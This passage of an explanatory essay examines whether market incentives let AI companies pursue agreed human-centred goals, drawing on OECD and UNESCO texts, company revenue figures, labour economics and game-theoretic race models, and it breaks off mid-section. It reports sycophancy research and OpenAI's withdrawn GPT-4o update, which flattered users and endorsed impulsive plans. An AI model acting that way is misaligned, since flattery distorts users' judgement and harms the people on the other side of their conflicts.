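# Market incentives and collectively agreed human-centred goals in AI development

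## What would it mean for agreed human-centred goals to shape AI?

The companies that design most of the artificial intelligence (AI) people use have to earn revenue, raise capital and keep up with rivals. A human-centred goal for AI design describes what the technology should do for people, such as protect their safety, autonomy, skills or livelihoods. The goal is collectively agreed if the people it affects, or their representatives, could take part in the procedure that adopted it. A goal that a company adopts alone is not collectively agreed, even if it is excellent.

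An agreed goal shapes AI only if it changes a design decision. Design decisions come in a rough order, and different people make them.

### The decisions behind an AI product

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, set out the phases of an AI system's life in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from planning and data collection through building, testing and release to monitoring and retirement. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes a wider view in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which fits commercial products better because it starts with research and includes financing and trade.

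The first stage is research, where a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable general models, chooses which abilities to pursue. Its founders and research leaders have the main say. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. He based this on the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing. The field's habits also influence research. An article on the OECD's website, *We can shape policies to steer AI towards inclusive growth*, pointed out that researchers mostly score models by whether they match or beat a human at a task. Scoring how well a person and a model work together would reward different research.

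Engineers then choose the text, code and images a model learns from, and the tasks and ratings they use to reward it. For a tutoring model, for instance, they decide whether to reward answers that contain the solution or answers after which the student can solve the next problem alone. Companies also publish behaviour documents, which state how their models should behave, and a business that builds on a model can add its own instructions.

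Executives and product managers decide what to sell, such as a subscription, an office tool or a free service with advertisements, and whom to sell it to. The buyer then decides how to use it. For example, an employer can use the same model to coach new staff or to avoid hiring them.

### Where the money comes from

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), listed the company's sources of income as consumer and workplace subscriptions, usage-based fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising and commerce in the free tier. Annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and computing capacity grew almost in step, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Friar described a loop in which revenue pays for the computing power needed for the next models. Sales therefore affect research, because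 a product that earns less this year leaves less money for training next year.

Business customers now have the most influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was earning more from them than from consumers, with total revenue running at $40 billion a year. Anthropic depends on them even more. The investor-data firm PitchBook (2026) put their share of its revenue at 80%, and Sacra, an investor-research site, reported that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These buyers want capability at a good price. Friar, OpenAI's CFO, told shareholders that business customers had moved to "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence". That calculation is unlikely to include a tool's effect on an employee's skills over five years.

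OpenAI's advertising business is still small, but the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Annualized ad revenue reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Ads and flat-rate subscriptions create different incentives. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer visits can bring in more money. Subscribers pay a flat fee while every message uses computing power, so the most profitable subscriber values the service enough to renew but uses it sparingly.

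Investors supply money ahead of revenue and expect growth in return. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing, according to Mowshowitz, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It can cover that spending only if it grows very fast.

### Three goals and the official wording

One possible goal is that a chatbot should not foster dependence. Its users should be able to stop when they like, keep other sources of advice and company, and still make decisions without it. Whether a chatbot meets this goal depends mostly on how engineers reward and instruct the model, and advertising gives them a reason to encourage dependence. OpenAI makes a similar promise in the advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is narrower than the goal, since a person can come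 to depend on a chatbot they use for only ten minutes a day. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the promise would be harder to keep than the company's promises about personal data.

A workplace tool that raises workers' skill leaves them able to do more than before, even without the tool. Whether a tool does this depends on both the developer and the employer. A company can also easily claim this goal without meeting it. According to the OECD article, many AI companies call their products "human-augmenting" when the augmentation may be no more than invasive surveillance of workers.

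A limit on military use is mainly a decision about customers. A developer might sell translation and logistics software to an army but refuse to supply a system that picks targets without a human decision. This is awkward because the customers are governments, which would normally enforce an agreed goal. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, does not cover national defence.

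Official statements of human-centred goals are much more general than these examples. The five OECD AI Principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. More than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities did preparatory work for the OECD's text, which ministers adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2024. It can therefore fairly be called collectively agreed, at least through representatives. UNESCO's member states adopted their longer text in November 2021. Neither text is legally binding.

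| Goal | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that does not foster dependence | Respect for the "autonomy of individuals"; safeguards for human agency and oversight | Research on addiction and social isolation; guidelines covering chatbots and companion robots |
| A workplace tool that raises skill | "Augmenting human capabilities"; training and job quality as tasks for governments | Retraining for workers at risk; AI in education that supports learning "without reducing cognitive abilities" |
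| A limit on military use | No provision | As a rule, humans keep life-and-death decisions |

UNESCO's wording comes closer to the three cases, but most of these provisions recommend that governments study a problem, write guidelines or pay for training. Neither text specifies whether a chatbot may message a lonely user to restart a conversation. UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions is the most definite entry, but the words "as a rule" allow exceptions.

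The OECD used broad wording because it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and this probably made it easier for so many governments to agree. The standard has also been useful to lawmakers. According to the OECD, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system. A shared definition establishes which systems a rule covers, but somebody still has to decide what the rule requires of them, for example by turning "autonomy" into an instruction that a product team could follow or break.

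### Direct and social alignment

If somebody does write that instruction, it matters whose goals the system pursues. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022) argued in *Aligned with Whom?* that the word covers two different problems. A system has direct alignment when its goals match those of its operator, their term for whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when its goals match the broader goals of society, which take into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

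They illustrated the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and keeps running it. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. In another version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark, and the same software becomes a failure of direct alignment because its effects are no longer what he wants.

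Direct alignment takes three steps: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. Better engineering can improve each step, but none of them gives the operator a reason to care about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are not included in its price. Mark does not pay for polarisation, and there will be more of it if his engineers get better at building what he asks for. Similarly, a chatbot that holds attention as intended is directly aligned with the company that runs it, and a targeting system that strikes whatever its commanders choose is directly aligned with the army.

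The dependent chatbot user fits this scheme less neatly because they are a party to the transaction. Korinek and Balwit still count manipulating consumers as an externality, on the grounds that it affects people without their agreement. Reasonable people will disagree about whether someone who returns to a chatbot every evening has agreed to the effect.

An AI system can be socially aligned even if its operator does not remove every harm to others. According to Korinek and Balwit, a system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Most societies also accept that a company may take customers from a competitor. Social alignment does not require a complete list of what society wants either. Majority votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual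 preferences, short of dictatorship, avoids such problems in general. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing how B and C compare, and a system is socially aligned as long as its choices do not contradict the rankings people broadly share.

An operator's good intentions cannot fully replace agreement. An operator who sincerely acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes what Korinek and Balwit call a "dictator", and nobody can correct the mistake without some democratic process. Korinek and Balwit look instead to social norms, laws, taxes and subsidies, and rules that apply to AI systems directly. These all work by changing what an operator chooses to do, so their effect depends on how much choice the operator has.

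### Room

Room is the range of design choices that a company can make, or that others can force on it, without losing its place in the market. Customers partly determine this range. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". That threat leaves little room for changes that make a model noticeably worse or more expensive. It hardly affects changes that cost little, such as keeping ads away from conversations about mental health, which OpenAI promised to do in its first ad tests.

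The room companies have to put human-centred goals ahead of revenue can shrink or grow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that he personally disliked advertising, but by January 2026 the company had announced its first ads. heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* tentatively attributed the change to losses in the billions. If a law bars every chatbot company from rewarding its models for long conversations, however, a company that complies no longer loses users to one that does not.

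Outsiders cannot easily measure any of this. A company's claim that it cannot afford to give something up is weak evidence, because it may simply be unwilling. What happens to its customers and funding after it does so, by choice or because a rule requires it, is better evidence.

### Three claims about markets

People who argue about markets and human-centred goals often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

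One claim is that markets already deliver such goals. Friar gave a company's version of this claim, saying that revenue should grow with the value that users receive and that "If it does not add value, it does not belong." Evidence for the claim would include products that met a goal without outside pressure, even though missing it would have been more profitable. It would count as evidence if OpenAI's ad income grew as planned while independent studies found no rise in dependence among its users. Customer satisfaction would not be enough, since Mark's advertisers were presumably satisfied too.

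A different claim is that governments, buyers or workers can make markets deliver agreed goals. The essay *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, published by Project Syndicate, argued that governments must help to design AI systems and shape markets as well as regulate. The OECD article gave reasons to think this is possible, because taxes, limits on labour mobility and public research budgets already affect whether developers build AI that replaces workers or AI that assists them. Evidence for the claim would be a product that differs, in a way that favours the goal, from what the same company sold before the intervention or from what companies sell where nobody intervened. A signed pledge or a new compliance department does not show such a change. The companies also have to survive, because a rule that drives a product off the market has not reshaped it.

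Some claim that markets cannot deliver such goals whatever anyone does, usually because of competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If every frontier company believes this of itself, none will abandon that line of research alone. But if one company tries alone and fails, that shows only that it could not succeed alone, and a rule for all of them might still work. Showing that markets cannot deliver these goals at all would require cases in which a serious attempt did bind the main competitors and still failed, because buyers went to suppliers it didn't cover, companies found a way round it, or a government gave it up for fear of falling behind.

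The answer may differ between goals. Employers might pay for a tool that raises workers' skills once a tax or purchasing rule makes it worthwhile, but a limit on military use might still collapse as soon as one large army found another supplier.

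## Why might markets build AI that people would not choose?

Companies build what customers will pay for, but those customers often don't have to live with the result. For instance, employers choose the software their staff must use. People who choose a chatbot for themselves can also pick one they would reject on reflection, because they judge each answer separately by how pleasant it is. Economists have studied employers' choices for longer, mostly by looking at the effect of those choices on wages.

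### What makes a technology good for workers

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. According to the paper, expertise commands a high wage when valuable work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards in the United States protect children's lives, but almost any adult can learn the job within three days, and they typically earn about $40,000 a year. Air traffic controllers train for years and earn about $145,000.

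Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by what they do to that value.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
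| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A device that lets a technician read blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people do work that did not exist before | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must plan and install | Up | Yes |

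Faster tools do not reliably raise pay. An electrician with a better cable stripper finishes more installations, but if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises, the electrician earns less. New tasks require expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so people can learn them without undercutting anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore describe technology that creates new tasks as the only kind that is unambiguously pro-worker.

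Three imaginary AI tools would affect aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000, in different ways. A repair guide would lead any untrained person through the job, so airlines could stop paying for certified skill. A diagnostic assistant would help trained mechanics with difficult faults and paperwork, making all of them more capable but exposing experienced mechanics to competition from novices. A retraining tool would prepare mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no incumbents. An airline has an obvious reason to buy either of the first two, but much less reason to pay for a tool that helps its mechanics leave for a company such as SpaceX.

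New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. In 2018, more than six in ten US workers worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, where machines were also displacing people. After that, it shifted towards professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

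Employers can also use the same technology either to support workers or to control them. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, suggests how to remove a grease stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technically, and say they cannot tell which use of such software will be more profitable. If employers find control more profitable, they could turn a tool designed to support workers into one that monitors them.

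### Why employers may buy the wrong machine

Employers should want tools that make their workers more productive, so if they reject such tools, something else must be influencing the choice. One candidate is the wage premium, which economists call a rent: the part of a worker's pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $25. The firm buys the machine and gains $5 an hour, while the worker moves to the other job and loses $10. Society loses $5 overall, because it uses $25 worth of equipment to free up labour worth $20 elsewhere. The firm gains from any machine that costs less than $30 an hour, but society gains only if the machine costs less than $20.

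Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, prove the general version. Let w be a group's base wage and μ the premium in one task, written as a multiple of that wage. Let μ̄ be the group's average premium across the tasks its members do, ψ a worker's output, and c the machine's cost per unit of output. Automating the task is inefficient when

wμ/ψ > c > wμ̄/ψ

In the example, w is $20, μ is 1.5, and μ̄ and ψ are both 1, so the machine's $25 falls between $30 and $20.

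Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated how much this mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than their labour was worth elsewhere. Within the affected groups, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with such premiums would be expected. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but automating high-premium jobs in particular cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

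These figures describe industrial robots and office software, and AI may not repeat them. They also depend on wage premiums that don't adjust. In the example, any wage between $20 and $25 would leave both the firm and the worker better off than if the firm used the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result fails where the two sides bargain this efficiently. It holds only if something prevents the deal, such as a national union contract, a licensing rule or the firm's need to pay well to keep staff motivated.

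An economist who cared only about output could recommend abolishing the premium. The firm would then keep the worker at $20 and not buy the machine, but the worker would still lose $10. The waste is a reason to change which machines firms buy, but protecting the $30 wage also requires an argument about who should get what.

Employers may have other reasons to prefer replaceable staff. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers in conflict with a union may automate to strengthen their bargaining position, even if another tool would raise output more. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models a firm that chooses how specialised to make its jobs. Specialised jobs are more productive, but they give workers bargaining power, so the firm specialises less than a planner who cared enough about workers would. The paper gives standardised fast-food work as a possible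 example.

AI can also weaken workers without replacing them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a large contractor, used cameras in the homes of call-centre employees in Colombia. Software flagged people who ate at their desks or looked at a phone, and it sent screenshots to managers. A manager who can enforce effort this way has less need to encourage it with higher pay.

### Why developers may offer little else

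A developer who expects employers to want automation will build automation. A company that spotted unmet demand for pro-worker tools could make money by correcting this, but Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why the correction may be slow. The leading AI companies have already built their sales and engineering around automation software. Start-ups follow their lead because they build on those companies' platforms, sell to them or hope to be bought by them. A pro-worker tool may need years of development while an automating one is ready to sell, and workers may not want to learn to use it.

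They also blame the field's ambitions. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of several leading companies, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers who pursue that goal will spend little time on tools that work only when an electrician uses them. Investors who expect AGI within a few years have no reason to fund such tools either.

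Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about what companies are building is anecdotal, that no authoritative estimates exist, and that pro-worker tools might be less profitable or not yet feasible. Their examples show that markets do produce some of these tools. The electrical company Schneider Electric developed an assistant that drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct, which reportedly halved the time a report takes. Developers at a Chinese delivery platform built a voice tool for couriers with hearing impairments, who had received worse reviews because they could not phone customers. The tool closed the gap in reviews, and these couriers, who tended to be more experienced, then outperformed their colleagues. In each case the company profited directly from making its workers more capable.

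### Choosing technology for its effect on incomes

Even if no wage includes a premium, a market can produce outcomes that people would reject. In the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations are desirable for workers when safety nets are costly or inefficient.

In the basic model, people earn income from the labour and capital they own, and the choice of technology, A, affects what each of them earns. Firms choose the A that maximises total output. A planner cares about how much each person's income is worth to that person, but cannot move money between people and can change incomes only through A. The planner therefore adjusts the technology until

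Σ θᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ) · ∂yᵢ/∂A = 0

Here yᵢ is person i's earnings, ∂yᵢ/∂A is the effect of a small change in technology on those earnings, uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to that person of one more dollar of consumption, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. A small change is desirable if the sum is positive. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft derives this condition, and their 2025 version keeps it.

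Suppose an innovation raises owners' income by $6 and lowers workers' income by $4. Output rises by $2, so firms adopt the innovation. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to a worker as to an owner, the workers' loss counts as 8 against the owners' gain of 6, so a planner would reject it.

The model of automation in the 2021 draft illustrates the trade-off. Each task uses either capital or labour, and if capital makes up 40% of the economy's resources, the market automates 40% of tasks. This maximises output, and owners receive 40% of it. A planner who weights owners at 20% and workers at 80% would automate between 20% and 40% of tasks. Calculating from the model's formula, automating 30% would reduce output by about 2% compared with the market outcome, raise workers' income by 14% and reduce owners' income by 27%.

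Taxing owners and paying workers can achieve the same thing. With 40% of tasks automated, output stays at its maximum, and a transfer could give workers the same 14% while leaving owners better off than under the planner's limit. In this example, that holds as long as less than about a fifth of the money is lost to administration or weaker incentives. Steering technology is worth more when transfers work badly, which is also a general result in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2026 version. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes the case for transfers. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of those it complements, and a tax on the winners can leave both groups better off. The required tax rate starts at zero and at first rises as the displaced workers' wages fall.

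Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology devalues labour, the case for steering it first becomes stronger and then weaker. Early on, falling wages mean that more people need costly transfers, and technology that supports wages saves some of that cost. But steering helps workers only through their wages, so it helps them less as wages fall. A 10% raise adds $3 an hour to a $30 wage but only 30 cents to a $3 wage. Beyond some threshold, it makes more sense to let machines produce as much as possible and share the proceeds.

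After that point, Korinek and Stiglitz would steer technology increasingly towards human well-being and less towards the productivity of labour. Work also gives people identity, company and a sense of purpose. Wages do not fully reflect these benefits, so firms give them too little weight when they choose technology. In the 2021 draft, these benefits get more weight as everyone receives more income without working. Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends supporting work now while building institutions that could later pay everyone a share of non-labour income. The theory doesn't predict when the threshold will be reached, so it is hard to know when to switch.

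The word "augmenting" is a poor guide to what helps workers. If production requires both workers and machines, better machines can raise wages more than tools that let each worker do more. Ride-hailing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, which effectively increased the supply of driving. Korinek and Stiglitz think this lowered the return to each driver's work.

### The critics

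The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of pro-worker AI is inconsistent. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability widely also tends to reduce its price. Universal schooling, which few people would call anti-worker, similarly eliminated the premium that people once earned for being able to read and write.

Gans is right that "pro-worker" does not mean "desirable". Acemoglu and colleagues agree, and they classify expertise-levelling tools as ambiguous without condemning them. But the objection still matters if "pro-worker" is to become an agreed goal. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, ride-hailing opened taxi work to millions of people who evidently preferred it to their alternatives. Average earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. A public that wanted to help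 workers would first have to decide whether it meant the existing drivers or the new ones.

Gans also argues that policymakers should begin with something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that many of the proposed policies have no clear link to such a failure. The wage premium meets this requirement better than Gans allows, because it is a specific distortion whose cost Acemoglu and Restrepo have estimated. It would support changing the tax treatment of labour and software, for example, but not obviously the proposals to build AI expertise in government or loosen occupational licences.

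In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, the unregulated market is efficient in the usual sense, since nobody could gain without someone else losing. The planner intervenes because the resulting incomes are too unequal and transfers are imperfect. Gans could accept all of their mathematics and still object that no market has failed. Whether that matters depends on whether governments should correct only inefficiency or also distributions that people find unfair.

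The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, doubts that governments could steer AI development even if they had good reasons to. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. A government that had tried to protect existing jobs from these inventions might have prevented the new jobs that followed.

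These cases are good evidence against confident predictions about a single invention. But pay can fall even when new jobs appear, and Acemoglu and colleagues use ride-hailing, which AEI counts as a success, as an example of the loss of valuable expertise. AEI adds that higher productivity will eventually raise wages. British wages did rise during industrialisation, but only after weavers' earnings had fallen by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. According to Korinek, median real wages in the United States have grown by barely 10% since 1980, while output per person has roughly doubled.

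Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the more fundamental an invention is, the harder its effects are to predict. They suggest that governments could commit in advance to measures that take effect once an innovation's consequences are clear. This would require less foresight from officials, but developers would still have to guess how officials would later judge their product.

### Does AI still need the experts?

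Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement for most expert work. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless; nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented values. They cite an AI-run vending machine that stocked live fish and gave away PlayStations because customers persuaded it to. A collaborative tool can be useful without being flawless, as a stethoscope is to a doctor even though it doesn't always give the right answer.

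Recent results have weakened this view for work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

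A client who can recognise good work may not need a flawless tool. If each attempt costs little, the client can use a tool that fails on more than half of its projects and throw away the failures. One experienced designer might then check work that several designers used to produce. A firm that works this way still needs experts, as Acemoglu and colleagues say, but fewer of them. It may also stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts.

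The index covers remote freelance projects, so it gives no direct evidence about repairing aircraft, nursing or teaching a class, the kinds of work in which Acemoglu and colleagues see the most promise for collaboration. For digital work, however, it is becoming harder to argue that companies are overlooking profitable pro-worker tools. If AI can finish the job alone, an employer may rationally prefer that, and the case for a collaborative tool then has to rest on wage premiums, incomes or what work does for people.

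### What people reward in a chatbot

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbots fit consumers' wishes less well than they appear to, even though consumers buy them for themselves. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate individual answers, they tend to favour those that agree with them, especially if a correction would threaten their identity or status. Companies use such ratings in training, so a model can learn to tell people what they like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

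Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a flattering or a non-flattering answer. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model.

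In both experiments, participants who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less willing to repair the relationship because the flattering answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Cheng and colleagues found these effects across a broad population and concluded that they are not confined to vulnerable or inexperienced users.

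OpenAI's finance chief proposed that revenue should grow with the value users receive. The flattering model looks like a good product by that standard, because its users value it more. The friend or partner on the other side of the conflict bears some of the harm but has no say in the purchase. The experiments do not show that people knowingly choose flattery, because nobody offered participants a choice between two honestly labelled models. Participants also reported whether they intended to return after only a short exposure, and people might tire of constant praise over several months.

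OpenAI ran into the same problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

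The withdrawal is also the best evidence here that a company can lose by pleasing people too much. Users noticed, complained and shared absurd examples, and OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its tests. But that version was obviously bad. It is much harder to notice when a model sides with its users somewhat more often than a friend would, and the experiments suggest that many people think such a model is better.

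### When buyers reward something better

Buyers have stronger reasons to demand quality when they themselves pay for mistakes. A business whose software invents figures has to correct them or compensate customers, and one whose software leaks data has to deal with the breach. This should favour reliable and secure products, particularly now that OpenAI and Anthropic both get most of their revenue from business customers. Schneider Electric, for instance, kept engineers in charge of correcting its assistant's recommendations. Removing them would have saved more labour, but an error in an electrical system could have cost the company or its client far more than that saving.

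Demand from companies can support some human-centred goals without intervention. For example, a hospital and its patients both want fewer wrong diagnoses. But this demand gives much weaker support to goals whose benefits go to people other than the buyer. The same hospital may gain little from a tool that teaches its junior doctors to diagnose without help if they then leave for another employer. Evidence that companies pay for reliability therefore does not show that they would pay to preserve skill or reduce dependence.

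Markets limit even honesty, which most users say they want. Kazeev and Phan expect users to abandon an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch. They suggest a workable compromise in which the model writes the persuasive pitch but refuses to invent a customer's testimonial. They want developers to hold models to a standard somewhat higher than the surrounding society's and to raise it as institutions allow.

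## Can AI companies hold to such goals while they compete?

A company that wants to make its chatbot flatter users less, or to test a model for longer before release, has to consider what its rivals will do. Economists analyse such decisions as games, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model and can either be careful or rush. The numbers below stand for everything that matters to a company, including its profits and its worries about accidents.

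| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 2 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

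A penalty for rushing can reverse the result if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is large enough. If the expected penalty is above 2, a company that rushes gets less than 6 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a rushing one, so care is better in both cases. A regulator that catches one offender in four would need a fine above 8. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company would be careful if its rival rushed, but would still rush if its rival was careful.

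Companies that compete repeatedly may stay careful without a regulator. Suppose two companies each stay careful until the other rushes, and then rush in every later round. If rushing gains a company 2 points now but loses it 3 in every later round, staying careful is better as long as the chance of another round is always above 40%. This works only if companies can see what their rivals do, and much of a frontier company's training and testing is hidden. It also fails if a company believes that whoever finishes first will win permanently, because it then expects no later rounds in which it could lose points.

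### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that last case as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A team values winning without a disaster at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

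Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The team in second place can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of avoiding disaster and so the value of winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will hold back only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, and this limits the leader to

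s = Δ/e

or to full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also grew as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind sees that it has to cut its precautions, while a team that is unsure might cut them for nothing. This complicates the usual case for openness, because companies need to see each other's precautions to reward care, but seeing each other's progress may make them race harder.

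The model leaves out some of the reasons real companies have to be careful. For example, a business customer may leave a supplier after an accident, and several AI companies can make money at the same time. The model fits a race to automate AI research better than it fits the market for office software.

### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies' existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be too weak and that competition may weaken them further. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of these correspond to numbers in the two-company game:

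- Shared upside: both companies gain a lot when both are careful (the 6).
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival rushes (the 2).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by rushing when its rival is careful (the 8).
- Shared downside: both companies suffer when both rush (the 3).
- High trust: each company is confident that the other will be careful.

Trust makes no difference in the original game, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still prefers the 8 it gets from carelessness to the 6 it gets from care. But suppose customers come to value safety so much that mutual care is worth 9 to each company. Care is then the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful, so trust can change what companies choose. Meetings and public promises between companies can therefore help in some markets and be useless in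 others. A penalty works by reducing the advantage of carelessness.

### What companies did with their promises

If the theory is right, companies will keep promises that cost them little or help them sell, and neglect those that are expensive or hard to check. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

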